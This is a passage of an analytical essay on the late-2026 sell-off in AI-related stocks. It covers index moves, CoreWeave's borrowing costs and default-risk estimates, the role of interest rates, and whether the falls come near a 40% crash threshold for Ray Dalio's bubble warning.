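The fall of 22 October started in Asia, where the Kospi lost another 3.5%, and spread to Europe and America. AsiaOne's *Sharp drops for AI stocks overwhelm markets worldwide as oil prices jump* (2026), an Associated Press story, lists high AI share prices and the cost of borrowing for data centres and chips as worries. Shares in Lam Research, which makes chip-making equipment, fell 11.8% even though its results were slightly better than expected, because the midpoint of its profit forecast was a little low. Meta said it would create a new class of shares to help pay for AI. In August, Dalio had named a large supply of new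 shares as a possible trigger for the bubble bursting, though Meta's disappointing profit makes it hard to tell how much the plan mattered.

Government bond yields fell steeply that day, from 5.13% to 4.97%, because the fall in shares frightened investors into buying bonds.

Another sell-off came on 5 November. *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (Associated Press, 2026) described it as a "wipeout" for shares tied to data centres. The main indices fell in November, despite a gain on the last day (Revell, *Stocks wrap up negative November on a positive note*, 2026).

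AI shares were recovering by then. On 1 December the Nasdaq rose 1.3% to 24,800, and technology analyst Luke Lango said sellers were "running out of ammunition" (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026)). Three days later the index closed at 24,187, lower than at the end of November.

Company news dominated the market on 4 December. OpenAI's annualized revenue, about $50 billion, had hardly grown in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. Nvidia fell 7.8% after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. The day before, senators had questioned its chief executive about chips that ended up in China. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) covers both companies. In Tokyo, shares of SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, were up 15% before closing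 down 7%.

### AI shares and the rest of the market

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, gives a rough idea of how shares did outside the AI boom, though it includes Nvidia and a few other technology companies:

| | 6 to 22 October | 22 October to 4 December | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones | +2.6% | −4.0% | −1.5% |
| S&P 500 | −2.0% | −4.8% | −6.7% |
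| Nasdaq | −5.8% | −7.0% | −12.4% |
| Ten-year yield, percentage points | −0.31 | +0.05 | −0.26 |

In the first two weeks, investors mostly sold AI shares rather than shares in general. Shares in two-thirds of S&P 500 companies rose on 22 October, even though the index had its worst day since July. The losses then spread and the Dow fell too, though by less than the Nasdaq.

The pattern of 22 October returned on 4 December, when more companies in the S&P 500 were rising than falling an hour before the close. On 2 December, investors moved money from technology into health care and other cheaper shares, and the Dow completed its longest run of gains since May 2025, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

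Such moves suggest that many investors wanted to keep owning shares but had become less confident about AI. They are hard to explain as a general rush for cash, because people who sell shares to pay a debt or a tax bill don't put the proceeds into health-care shares.

Diversification, which Dalio had recommended in Singapore, worked well over these two months. A ten-year Treasury bond gains about 2% in price when its yield falls by 0.26 points, and it also pays interest. An investor with half their money in the S&P 500 and half in these bonds would have lost less than 2.5%. The bonds did well even though Dalio had worried that governments were selling too many of them.

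### The debt of AI borrowers

The price of CoreWeave's debt was the clearest sign that higher rates were doing harm. In June the company sold a bond that paid 9.625%. *Red hot CPI report fuels AI rout* (Mikolajczak, Kumar R and Chauhan, 2026, Reuters) reported that buyers wanted a 15% yield by mid-October. If the bond had five years left, that increase would have cut its price from $100 to about $82.

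Government bond yields had risen by only about a percentage point since June, so most of the 5.4-point increase in CoreWeave's bond yield must have come from fears about the company itself. If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, the extra yield over Treasuries implies a yearly chance of default of about 9% in June and 16% in October. Both figures are probably too high, but the near-doubling is hard to dismiss. CoreWeave had borrowed $22 billion through bonds and $26 billion through loans. Its chief executive told staff that the market was behaving "irrationally".

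Ross Mayfield, an investment strategist at the American firm Baird, thought that long-term rates above 5% were a problem for "the marginal borrower" and made conditions much harder for companies below the four big hyperscalers. His view seems to match what happened in the debt market, where the extra yield on ordinary investment-grade bonds had barely changed.

Shareholders were less selective and sold even Nvidia, which has ample profits and no trouble borrowing. Its shares fell 4.4% on 22 October and 7.8% on 4 December. Fear of defaults can't directly explain much of those falls. But if financially weak customers such as CoreWeave can't borrow, they will buy fewer of Nvidia's chips, and the lower expected sales can reduce Nvidia's share price.

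Both worries hurt Oracle's shares, which fell on 4 December to their lowest level in more than three years.

### Were interest rates to blame?

Of the three days in the first table with known figures, yields jumped on one and fell on two. Three days are too few to support a conclusion, and the 22 October figures are ambiguous because the fall in shares pushed yields down.

Trading on 4 December is a cleaner test of whether high yields were the main thing holding AI shares back. A weak jobs report came out before the American stock market opened, and the ten-year yield dropped from 5.07% to 5.01%. AI shares fell even so, while homebuilders, which benefit from cheaper mortgages, gained, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). On 1 December, AI shares had risen even though the yield went back above 5%.

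The valuation formula shows roughly how much other news must have mattered. A fall in the discount rate from 8% to 7.73%, about as large as the fall in the ten-year yield, would raise the price of the share with 4% growth by 7% and the price of the share with 6% growth by 16%. If the share with 6% growth fell 12.4% instead, as the Nasdaq did, investors would have had to cut their estimate of its long-run growth to a little under 5.5%, or demand about half a percentage point more return for risk.

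Pástor and Veronesi's work allows for either. OpenAI's missed target is the kind of bad news about profits that they blamed for the Nasdaq crash. Their 2009 paper's explanation, risk that investors can't avoid by diversifying, seems weaker here because spreading money beyond AI worked quite well.

Dalio still has a reasonable defence. Higher rates can take months to do harm, and AI companies don't borrow at the government's rate. CoreWeave's borrowing costs rose far more than Treasury yields, and lenders can keep charging a weak company more after Treasury yields start to fall. He could also say that the worst two weeks for the weakest borrowers came just after yields peaked. On this reading, high rates showed investors which companies were fragile, and investors then began to doubt the others.

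That version is plausible but harder to test than what he said in Singapore, where he pointed to rates going much higher. Rates instead fell slightly, though short-term rates may still rise. On 4 December, traders saw a roughly 95% chance that the Fed would add another quarter point at its 8–9 December meeting. After the jobs report, they expected two further increases in 2027 instead of three.

### How far AI shares are from a burst

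Without a threshold, any short decline in share prices could count as the bubble bursting. Under Greenwood and colleagues' definition of a crash, applied to Dalio's warning, the bubble will have burst if AI shares fall 40% from a high by 7 October 2028. On 4 December, they were well short of a 40% fall.

The Nasdaq includes many companies that have little to do with AI, but it is a useful minimum. The index would have to lose another 32% to reach about 16,560, which is 40% below its 6 October close. It had not entered a bear market, which would begin at about 22,080.

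AI shares had probably fallen somewhat more than the S&P 500, which lost 6.7%. If JPMorgan's 30 AI-linked companies still made up about 44% of the index and all other companies stayed flat, AI shares fell about 15%. If the others gained 2%, AI shares fell about 18%, and if the others lost 2%, they fell about 13%. All three estimates are less than halfway to the threshold.

How Dalio's warnings look depends heavily on the market used to judge them. The Kospi peaked in June, 16 days after he compared American shares with 1929 and 2000, and had fallen more than 40% by late July. Korean shares could make his June warning look brilliant, but he was talking about American shares, which went on to set records in October. It would be unfair to count the Kospi's fall by July towards his October warning. A 40% fall from about 7,000, where the index stood just before he spoke in October, would take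 it to around 4,200.

A loss of 6.7% in two months is also fairly ordinary. If share prices typically vary by 16% over a year, the typical variation over two months is:

16% × √(2/12) = 6.5%

The S&P 500 would do at least this badly in roughly one in seven two-month periods, with or without a bubble. The dot-com crash began much more sharply, with the Nasdaq losing about a third of its value within five weeks of its March 2000 peak.

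Two months of modest losses don't rule out a crash later, and the deadline for this warning is still 22 months away.
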